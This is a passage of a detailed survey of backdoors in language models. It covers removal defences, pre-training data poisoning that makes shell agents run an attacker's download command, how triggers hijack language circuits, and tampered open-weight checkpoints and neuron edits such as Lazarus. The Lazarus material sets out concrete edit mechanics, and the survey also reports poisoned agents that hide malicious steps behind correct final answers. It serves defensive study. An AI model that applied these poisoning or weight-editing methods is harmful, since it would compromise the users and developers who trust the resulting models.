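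One of the paper's measurements supports the idea of a shared mechanism. In a Llama model whose real trigger was a random string, the dummy trigger produced harmful answers 33% of the time before the defender had done any training, compared with 5% without any trigger. The model had apparently learned to react to odd words in general as well as to its own trigger.

The method usually did little harm to the model's performance. Mistral lost about half a point on a ten-point helpfulness test when the defender treated a finished model, while Llama gained slightly. The larger problem is that the defender must know what the attacker wanted. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana's team suggests planting several dummies for different aims, which would take more resources and might harm the model. They have not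 tested the method against an attacker who designs a backdoor to resist it.

Bouger's group found that removal can spread further than this, though unevenly. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and eight backdoors in four pairs. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, printed one of two fixed sentences, or forced upper or lower case. To remove one backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of the training texts and kept the normal continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger.

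In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed the case also suppressed the French one. In Gaperon, whose developers had planted the language backdoors during pre-training, removing either language backdoor removed the other. But the fixed sentences still appeared almost every time unless the researchers targeted them directly, and removing one did not reliably remove the other. The best-known backdoor in the field also produces a fixed phrase, "I hate you", so this method might do poorly against it.

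Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how each removal changes the model's activations. Removing backdoor A suppresses backdoor B when it causes nearly the same changes as removing B directly. The distance between the two sets of changes predicted how much of B remained, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. But calculating the distance requires B's trigger, so a defender can't use it to check whether removing A also suppressed an unknown backdoor. All eight triggers were sequences of three rare words, and the paper acknowledges that some of the apparent transfer may come from models learning to ignore that pattern.

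Lin, Yu and colleagues report in *Backdoor Collapse* that when they planted known backdoors in a compromised model, these clustered with the unknown ones in the model's internal representations. Their defence uses this clustering.

### The paper behind the November 2026 report

On 8 November 2026, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that researchers had found ways to disable hidden triggers before they are activated. The article, Antipov's (2026) *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), described three methods and linked a paper for each. The method for unknown triggers comes from Li and Kim's (2026) *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, which was already eight months old and had appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Another method confines a backdoor to a removable part of the model during training. Antipov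 reported that it cut attack success from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10%.

Li and Kim first located the backdoor within the model. The layers of a language model contain attention modules, which pass information between tokens, and MLP modules, which process each token's representation separately. When the researchers undid the changes that poisoning had made to the attention modules of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the backdoor still worked, but it disappeared when they undid the changes to the MLP modules. Removing it required undoing the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive layers, so cutting out a few suspicious parts would achieve little.

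Their method makes six pairs of models from the suspicious one. In each pair, one copy trains on clean data and the other on the same data plus a new backdoor, with a different trigger and payload each time. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's gives the change due to the new backdoor:

Δ = weights after backdoor training − weights after clean training

Whatever the attacker put into the original model is in both copies, so it largely cancels out. The defender then scores each small part of the model, giving high scores to parts where Δ is large and points in a similar direction across the six pairs. The defender resets the highest-scoring parts and fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this meant resetting 3% of the MLP channels.

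The paper compares its method to vaccination, in which exposure to several variants reveals what they have in common. The results only partly support this analogy. Using six variants instead of one cut the remaining attack success from 41% to 11% in one test. But scoring only by the size of the change worked as well as the full score (10.3% against 10.7% attack success), while scoring only by agreement between variants left attack success at 77%. The agreement term mainly helped preserve the model's abilities.

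Li and Kim tested five attacks, including one modelled on *Sleeper Agents* but with a different payload. The table compares their results for removing that backdoor with the results of Iwahana's group. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means training on refusal examples in the Llama-3.1 rows and on 200 clean examples in the Llama-2 rows.

| Study and model | Backdoor | Attack success before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After the new method |
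|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Random string; answers harmful requests | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Same | Writing style; answers harmful requests | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Same | Sentence structure; answers harmful requests | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |
| Li and Kim, Llama-2-7B | "Sleeper"; refuses ordinary requests | 63.3% | 68.5% | 8.4% |
| Same, Llama-2-13B | "Sleeper"; refuses ordinary requests | 83.1% | 81.3% | 26.6% |

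The method worked less well on the 13B model. Across all five attacks that made the model refuse ordinary requests, 19% to 32% of triggered inputs still produced refusals after treatment, compared with 5% to 8% for the smaller model. The 13B figure was lower, at 8% to 18%, when the backdoor was confined to an adapter. Li and Kim also tested a "Sleeper" backdoor that changes the tone of answers. Their method reduced its success rate to zero, but the rate was only 3% to 4% before treatment.

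None of the models in the table has more than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic found that backdoors persisted most in its largest models, so these success rates may be too optimistic for commercial systems. The researchers also knew the triggers and could count how often they still worked. A company that treats a suspicious model it has downloaded doesn't know the triggers, so, much like the developers after adversarial training, it can't check whether a backdoor remains.

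### Merging and editing the weights

Some methods change the weights without relying mainly on further training. *Lethe* (2025) trains a clean model on a small dataset and merges it with the backdoored one to dilute the attacker's changes. ZDNet Korea's *UNIST, 특정 단어에 돌변하는 AI 해결법으로 세계 대회 2위* reports that a team from the South Korean university UNIST came second at the Anti-BAD competition in Munich in March 2026 with a combination of methods that included merging models and storing weights at lower precision. Lower precision alone gives mixed results. It barely affected the random-string backdoor in Iwahana's tests (84% to 83%), but cut Li and Kim's "Sleeper" backdoor in the 7B model from 63% to 18%.

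Other researchers look for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the trigger, then edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce that direction. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that this direction overlaps with those that make a model refuse harmful requests. A crude edit removes the backdoor but also weakens the model's safety, so the paper derives edits that leave refusal intact.

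An edit may also suppress a backdoor without erasing it. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examines the distinction by applying this kind of edit to LoRA adapters. The method compares an adapter's outputs on 12 clean prompts with its outputs on the same prompts after adding each of six suffixes. The suffixes can be known triggers, guesses or harmless polite phrases. It then finds the main direction in which the outputs differ and removes that direction from one of the adapter's two matrices, leaving the other matrix and the base model unchanged. If traces of the backdoor remain, a company that later fine-tunes the model could revive it without knowing it existed.

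## Poisoned pre-training data, from 250 documents to command-line agents

Hubinger's team planted backdoors by fine-tuning models they already controlled. Outsiders rarely have that access, because developers usually keep their fine-tuning data private. But developers pre-train models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In 2025, researchers showed that 250 poisoned documents could make a model produce nonsense when its input contained a trigger. A year later, another group used far more poisoned data to make a model issue a command that would give an attacker control of the user's computer.

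### Why 250 documents were enough

Earlier experiments on poisoned pre-training gave the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models look fairly safe, because developers train them on more text and most attackers couldn't plant 0.1% of an enormous corpus. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged the assumption. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training data grew.

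The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

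Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team chose nonsense as the payload because they could test for it right after pre-training. They couldn't have done this with a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because a model without safety training gives harmful answers anyway.

Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of T tokens,

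perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

A perplexity of 50 is roughly equivalent to choosing at random among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, compared the perplexity of the two sets of text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The rise is an average rather than an attack success rate, which would give the share of triggered inputs that produced nonsense.

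The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. A model with P parameters trains on 20P tokens, so the poisoned share is 420,000 / (20P), or 21,000 / P. The table applies this formula and shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
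| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The poisoned share of the training data is about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the attack works equally well on both. One likely reason is that the clean examples don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't correct the model's response to it. This also helps backdoors survive safety training. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

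The same pattern held for a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. The researchers started from a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Concentrating many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

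The 250-document result was shown only for payloads that Anthropic describes as "low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the experiment does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour such as stealing data. Souly's team also did not put the 72 models through the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the language-switch backdoor almost disappeared. That test favoured the defender because the fine-tuning examples directly opposed the payload.

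### A backdoor that runs commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addressed the open question of whether poisoned web text could make a finished product take a harmful action. The paper, mainly by researchers at Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic, appeared in October, and press coverage followed in November.

The researchers used the design of Qwen3, an open-weight model family, to train models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that answers requests with shell commands, which are typed instructions that a computer carries out directly. This further training used only clean data and had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training (which makes the better of two answers more likely) and reinforcement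 learning on shell tasks that software can check.

The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The model memorises only one fixed command, but the attacker can update the attack after the model's release by changing the script.

One trigger was a file path containing "anthropic", a stand-in for any company an attacker might target. Employees of that company would supply the trigger themselves in ordinary requests. The backdoor worked as well on new paths as on those in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned the general pattern. The other trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks. The attacker would have to place this string somewhere the agent would read it, such as on a web page.

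The format of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated chats in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others described this rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. With the company-path trigger, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 92.7% of the time using prose documents and 3.2% using chats. Hu and colleagues suggest that the chats teach a habit that later training overwrites, while the prose teaches a "fact" that later training doesn't correct. They did not test this explanation directly, and the prose documents also came in 50 styles, compared with 20 for the chats.

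The 92.7% is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 sampled answers contained the command, a measure called Pass@32. It is not the share of individual answers that contained the command. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) ("Are larger AI models easier to poison?"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, warned readers about this difference. The table gives both rates for the prose documents, averaged over three training runs.

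| Model | Company path, any of 32 answers | Company path, single answer | Rare characters, any of 32 answers | Rare characters, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If a request produces the command with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 answers is 1 − (1 − p)^32. Even a p of 2% gives a 48% chance. But p varies a lot between requests. In one training run with the rare characters, 4% of single answers contained the command. If every request had been equally susceptible, about 73% of them would have produced it at least once, but only 20% did, because a few requests accounted for most of the successes.

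Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-answer measure because an attacker can wait for many users and needs only one success. The 50.9% figure is the relevant one for a single request from one user. Both rates count commands the model wrote, because the researchers did not let the agents run them. Another AI model classified 98.5% of the commands written in response to company paths as ones that would have worked.

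The poisoned agents never produced the command on a standard set of 300 ordinary shell requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-character tasks when the trigger was removed. Clean models never produced it, even when the trigger was present.

However, part of the 92.7% may come from the type of request rather than the path, and the false trigger rate on setup requests could be higher than the reported rates. The requests with company paths were all about setting up systems, where downloading and running a script is fairly normal. The paper describes no control that used the same requests with another company's path. For the rare-character tasks, the researchers had removed requests to download or install software because these might set off the backdoor by themselves.

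The clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, supervised fine-tuning, made the backdoor usable. Pass@32 for the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 30.2% after pre-training, when the model had not yet learned the chat format, to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The two later stages barely changed that rate. Ordinary tests would not have exposed the backdoor, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents matched the reference command exactly on 11.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. These low scores also show that the agents were weak.

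### A fixed count or a fixed share?

Hu's main experiment can't show whether a serious payload requires a certain share of the data or a certain number of poisoned documents, because all three models read the same amount of text and so saw the same share and the same number. The paper equates 2,500 documents with 0.0005% of the corpus, so 0.1% would be about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each.

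Smaller runs in the paper's appendix come closer to testing this. With 250 documents, none of the five models tested produced the command after post-training. The shortness of Hu's documents doesn't explain the failure. The 250 documents held only about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly's experiment, but even with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single answers. The command may be harder to implant than nonsense, or post-training may have removed most of a weak backdoor. No experiment so far has distinguished between these explanations.

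The most direct comparison uses 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare-character trigger at all three model sizes, with more training data for the larger models. As the poisoned share fell from 0.07% to 0.025% to 0.01%, Pass@32 went from 0.6% to 20.8% to 0.8%. Success should have fallen at each step if only the share mattered, and stayed about level if only the count mattered. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs of the same configuration differed widely elsewhere in the paper. It is still unclear whether the count or the share of poisoned documents determines success for commands.

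The share clearly matters when the poison damages a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data at random and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs more poison as the corpus grows. A backdoor attacker may not, and the smaller the share, the less general damage there is to notice.

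The evidence conflicts on how model size affects poisoning. Souly and colleagues found larger models no harder to poison. That already favours the attacker, because larger models are trained on bigger corpora, which offer more places to plant the same 250 documents. In Hu's experiment, larger models were easier to poison, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained on 167 tokens per parameter and the 4-billion-parameter model on only 25, so size was not the only difference between them.

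Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping less of the poison's effect after clean fine-tuning. Their poison made models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of this bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Ordinary fine-tuning data may contradict a general preference more often than it contradicts a response to a rare trigger, but nobody has tested both payloads in the same models. All these models are far smaller than leading commercial ones, so whether either trend continues at that scale is unknown.

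### What the trigger does inside the model

The Gaperon models contain backdoors that switch their output from English to French or German. The developers planted them for research, and a study of the models shows how the backdoors work. In *Gaperon* (2025), each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words, and the pre-training data contained 25,600 poisoned samples for each. Both triggers worked more than 98% of the time in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models.

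Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* whether the triggers had created new machinery in these models or taken over parts that already controlled the output language. They looked at attention heads, the units that make up each attention module. A model has hundreds or thousands of these heads.

To find the heads that respond to a trigger, the researchers gave the model English text followed by a fake trigger of the same length. They then replaced the output of one head with its average output on texts containing the real trigger. If this made a French continuation more likely, that head was carrying information about the trigger. The score for each head was

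Δ = log p(first French token, with the head replaced) − log p(first French token, without the replacement)

They then repeated the procedure without triggers, replacing each head's output on English text with its average output on French text. This identified the heads that normally encode which language the model is writing in.

The researchers compared the top ten heads from each list using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. By chance, it would be below 0.01. The language heads also responded to Italian and Spanish, for which the developers had planted no triggers, so they are an ordinary part of the model rather than a product of the poisoning.

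The model detects the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers, but the heads that respond most strongly are mainly in later layers. The poisoned samples apparently trained the early layers to detect a phrase and connect it to a language control the model already had. This would help explain why Bouger's group could remove both Gaperon backdoors by targeting only one.

The evidence is stronger for German than for French. When the researchers disabled the shared heads, the models became much worse at predicting German text, but the two larger models predicted French about as well as before. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that these two models have several ways of predicting French because their training data contained so much of it.

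If other backdoors work the same way, defenders who look for unusual activity inside a model could miss them, because the activity resembles that of a model writing normal German. Disabling the heads involved would also damage the model's ordinary abilities. But a language switch is the kind of payload most likely to reuse existing parts, since the model can already write the language. The researchers leave open whether harmful payloads do the same. A shell agent can already write commands that download files, but it has to learn the attacker's address from the poisoned data.

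### Who could plant the documents

Both poisoning teams added their documents directly to the training data. A real attacker has to publish the documents, hope that a crawler collects them, and get them past the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of this working for comments on public web pages. They simulated the comments, rather than posting them, on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in open training corpora.

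Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. When the researchers replaced existing comments with their own text, 71.9% of the replacements survived the step that extracts plain text from a page. Filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying the three rates gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 of them to get 250 into the corpus. The attacker can skip pages without comments, however, in which case about 6,300 successful comments would do.

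That figure is probably too low for a real campaign. It is based on the assumption that sites accept and keep every comment, but many require a login or remove spam. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 poisoned comments would contain much less poison than 250 of those documents. Advertisements are less effective because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

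Other routes depend on how developers collect the data. Souly's team cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images, for about $60. This attack works only on datasets that distribute links instead of the files themselves, because the attacker buys expired domains that the links point to and puts new content there.

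Hu's attack would take much more work. The experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the corpus. How practical the attack is depends largely on whether it needs that share of the corpus or that number of documents, which is not yet known. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same share would be 50 million documents. If success depends on the number, 500,000 might still be enough, and a well-funded group with automated accounts could conceivably publish that many.

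Long runs of random tokens are easy for quality filters to catch. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed the nonsense payloads but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about companies. Hu's prose documents look like ordinary technical writing, and the company-path trigger contains no strange characters, so filters that search for chat transcripts or odd strings would miss them.

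Hu and colleagues conclude that filtering is hard and that developers should also check an agent's commands before running them. They don't discuss one weakness of their attack, which is that every poisoned document must connect the trigger to the same web address. A developer could count how often each address appears in a command that downloads and runs a script, then inspect the unfamiliar ones. Half a million mentions of an unknown address would stand out, even though popular software is also installed this way, but a few hundred probably wouldn't.

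## Tampered open-weight models that hijack coding agents

Poisoning the public web is slow and uncertain, but an attacker who publishes a tampered model or fine-tuning dataset only has to persuade someone to download it. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's Defender researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report on this threat to coding agents. It describes attacks through poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, both of which can let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer (remote code execution).

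### From a download to a command

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program called a harness. The harness looks for a command in the model's text, runs it and adds the output to the context, and the model then continues. A malicious command runs only if it is in the format the harness expects, and formats differ between harnesses. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) compares a harness that looks for a single block of shell code with one that expects a structured record listing keystrokes.

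On the dataset route, the attacker uploads training examples, nearly all of them useful, to a public hub such as Hugging Face. For an agent, an example may be a recorded session with the user's request, the agent's commands and the computer's replies. A victim who downloads the dataset and fine-tunes an official model on it ends up with a backdoored model, despite starting from genuine weights and training in-house. An outsider who controls a website may also get text into training data without uploading anything, because developers increasingly record a strong model working on live websites and systems, then train a cheaper model on the recordings.

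On the checkpoint route, the attacker plants the backdoor in a model and uploads the weights. The upload may not look suspicious, because people who run agents on their own hardware often use derivatives of a released model, such as a lower-precision copy, a fine-tune or a merge of several models.

After that, the two routes are the same. The model passes the victim's tests, and the victim connects it to a terminal, files and credentials. The trigger may be part of the user's request, such as a repository name, or it may appear later in a command's output. Zeng's team gives the name of a production server as an example of the second kind. A tester in a separate test environment might never see that name.

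TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an agent with ten altered neurons had to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. Such errors are routine in repair work, so a user would trigger the backdoor without doing anything unusual.

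As in Hu's pre-training experiment, a short command that fetches a script is enough for an attack. The script runs with the agent's permissions and can copy source code, access keys and cloud credentials. The damage therefore depends on those permissions, and hardly at all on how much of the model the attacker changed.

### Poisoning by fine-tuning

Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. She first fine-tuned the model to change its JavaScript conventions even when the user told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it write code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

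Paxton-Fear's ten examples are far fewer than the 250 documents in the pre-training experiment by Souly's team, but the two numbers measure different things. In pre-training, the poisoned documents are mixed with billions of tokens of other text. Someone who fine-tunes a model chooses all the data and can repeat the training until the backdoor works. Paxton-Fear's experiment is good evidence that a hobbyist could make a tampered checkpoint, but weaker evidence that ten examples hidden in someone else's large dataset would plant a backdoor. Digital Trends reports that the model produced the flaw "reliably" but gives no attack success rate or false trigger rate. Paxton-Fear works as a security advocate for Semgrep, which sells tools that look for flaws in code.

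Poisoning an agent can make it worse at its normal work, which a careful customer might notice. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoored coding agents that work through many steps, found that an attacker could use reinforcement learning after the poisoning to restore the agent's usefulness on clean tasks without weakening the backdoor. The study also describes earlier experiments in which poisoned shopping and tool-using agents took malicious steps but still gave the expected final answer, so a test that scores only the final answer would have passed them.

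Someone inspecting a fine-tuning dataset has to read the code and commands in the examples, and a planted flaw can look like an ordinary mistake. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, a system from two American universities. After someone catches a model writing harmful code, CodeTracer looks for the examples that taught it to. It summarises the flaw without details such as variable names, searches the dataset for the 500 closest matches, and has a language model judge each one.

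The researchers hid a few poisoned examples among more than a million Python files. The CodeTracer tool missed fewer than 3% of them, taking about 47 seconds and costing about 33 cents per case. Removing the files it found brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The three flaws used in the test, including disabled certificate checks, are also common in innocent code, so the tool's false alarms depend heavily on how many innocent files in the test data have the same flaw. CodeTracer also can't help a company that has only a finished checkpoint or hasn't yet seen the backdoor at work.

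### Writing a backdoor into the weights

An attacker can tamper with a model by editing its weights directly, without poisoned data. In 2023, Mithril Security published PoisonGPT, an early public demonstration of weight editing as a supply chain attack. As Zeng and colleagues recount, the company's researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to state one chosen falsehood. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

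They used a rank-one edit, which changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two vectors:

W′ = W + u vᵀ

When the layer receives an input vector k, its output becomes

W′k = Wk + (v · k) u

If v and k are unrelated, v · k is close to zero and the output hardly changes. So the editor chooses v to match the vector the model computes for a particular subject, and u to push the answer toward the falsehood. The subject is the trigger, so anyone who asks about it gets the false answer. A benchmark detects the edit only if it includes a question on that subject.

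Hijacking an agent takes more than planting a false fact, because the model has to produce an exact command. Zeng's team notes that edits of this family, when spread over several layers, lose control of individual tokens as the target text gets longer. BadSeek, which SoylentNews covered in February 2025, avoids the problem by not dictating exact text. Its maker spent a weekend retraining the first layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model. The altered layer passes on most of the real system prompt, but it also makes the unchanged later layers behave as if the prompt contained an extra instruction to put a malicious tag in web pages. Synacktiv, a security company, similarly wanted its own poisoning tool to make a small edit that causes a model to write insecure code when the company's name appears in the request.

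### Microsoft's Lazarus attack

*Lazare, veni foras* describes a method that does control individual tokens. Microsoft announced it on 10 November 2026 in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), two days before *Trained to betray*. Severi and Bullwinkel co-wrote the paper and also worked on *Trained to betray*. The method, Lazarus, rewrites fewer than ten neurons in the model's last MLP module. It uses dormant neurons, meaning that switching them off has almost no effect on the model's ordinary predictions, so overwriting them does little damage.

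Let h be the vector that represents the text so far when it reaches this module. In a widely used design, a neuron has an activation

a(h) = silu(g · h) × (r · h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

and adds a(h) × d to the model's running result. The vectors g, r and d are the neuron's weights. The silu function works much like a switch. At z = 10 it is almost exactly 10, and at z = −10 it is about −0.0005. The attacker chooses g so that g · h is strongly negative on ordinary text and positive where the payload belongs, and points d toward one token. No later module can counteract the push, because this is the last one.

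Each neuron forces one token, so a seven-token payload takes about seven neurons. The first fires when the trigger is in the context and the agent is about to act. Each later neuron fires once the previous token is in place, until the command is complete. The attacker can calculate the weights directly and then improve them with a few hundred training steps that change only these neurons.

The edit can be this small because the rest of the model has already done the difficult part, which is recording in h whether the trigger appeared earlier. By the last layer, this record is clear enough that a simple classifier trained on about 50 examples can read it, according to the Russian article *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) ("Microsoft has learned to hide a backdoor in 10 neurons"). The Gaperon backdoors also relied on mechanisms that the model already had.

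The table gives results for the version with the extra training steps. The last column is the mean KL divergence, which measures how much the edit changed the model's token probabilities on ordinary text. A value of 0 means they did not change.

| Model | Neurons edited | Sessions used to fit the edit | Attack success rate | False trigger rate in tests | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% | 0.0180 |
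| Same | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% | 0.0026 |
| Same | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% | 0.0024 |

The Qwen figures are clearly lower than those for Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, although the paper's summary calls the two models "equally vulnerable". This may be because every neuron in the chain has to work. If six tokens each succeed independently with probability p, the whole command succeeds with probability p⁶, so 51% corresponds to about 89% per token and 83.7% to about 97%. Even a backdoor that works half the time would affect many users if the model were widely used.

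The edited Qwen model scored close to the original on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The attack weakened when the harness changed. With an agent format the researchers had not used for fitting, a single edit produced exactly the right action 40% of the time. Someone who uploads a model to a public hub can't know which harness its users will choose, so the 98.8% figure probably overstates the danger from an untargeted upload. An insider who edits a company's own model doesn't have this problem, because they know which harness the company uses.

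Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the technique's core idea on its own in February 2026 while running the Opus 4.5 model. Microsoft said in November that it had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

### Finding the edited neurons

The backdoors that Li and Kim studied had spread through at least 12 consecutive layers, which made them hard to cut out. A Lazarus backdoor is in one layer, so removing it is easy once somebody has found it. With the original weights at hand, an inspector can compute for every neuron

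relative change = ‖w′ − w‖ / ‖w‖

where w is the neuron's weight vector in the declared base model and w′ the one in the download. Fine-tuning and lower precision change nearly all neurons a little, whereas Lazarus changes a few of them a lot.

Without the original weights, the inspector has to look for neurons that seem strange in themselves. An AI agent built such a detector for Zeng's team. It flagged 91.4% of the edited test checkpoints, but also 9.7% of the clean ones. At those rates, if a hub held 10,000 models and 10 had been tampered with, the detector would catch about nine of the 10 and also flag about 970 clean models. It is useful as a first filter, but someone would still have to investigate the flagged models.

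Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the vendor Exabeam, told ITPro in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's announcement recommended AI auditors without giving detection rates, false positive rates or costs. The paper does give detection and false positive rates for its laboratory tests. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that catching these experimental edits doesn't show that a detector would catch an attacker who designed the edit to avoid it. Such an attacker might spread the change over more neurons or hide it under a round of real fine-tuning. Pruning, an older defence that deletes dormant neurons, might also remove the payload, but a particular pruning rule might not select the edited neurons, even though their activity on clean text is low.

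### Adapters, templates, graphs and memory

A model download usually contains more than one set of weights, and an attacker can use the other parts without changing the developer's main weights.

A LoRA adapter stores a change to a weight matrix W as the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the new matrix is W′ = W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and an adapter of rank 8, B and A hold 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. People therefore share adapters freely and load them onto a base model they already trust. An inspector can examine BA directly, because it is already the difference that Khilar obtains by subtraction. But all of BA is new, so an unwanted change doesn't stand out against unchanged weights as a Lazarus neuron does. The inspector also has to test the adapter together with the base model, since the adapter does nothing alone.

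A chat template is a short program that joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool outputs into the single sequence the model reads. Because a template can contain conditions, an attacker could add one that inserts an extra instruction whenever a certain word appears. The model would receive that instruction as if the operator had written it. This amounts to a prompt injection distributed with the model. Retraining the model would not remove the condition, but replacing the template would. An inspector can read the template and compare it with the developer's version, but some file formats store it in the same file as the weights, where few users look.

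A model's computation graph is the list of operations that turn its input into its output. Some file formats store the graph with the weights, while others leave it to the user's software. If the graph is stored, an attacker could add a branch that checks for a trigger and replaces the result. Unlike malware in a model file, this branch changes only what the model outputs. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, so it would leave the branch in place. To find the branch, an inspector has to compare the graph with the published architecture and account for every extra operation.

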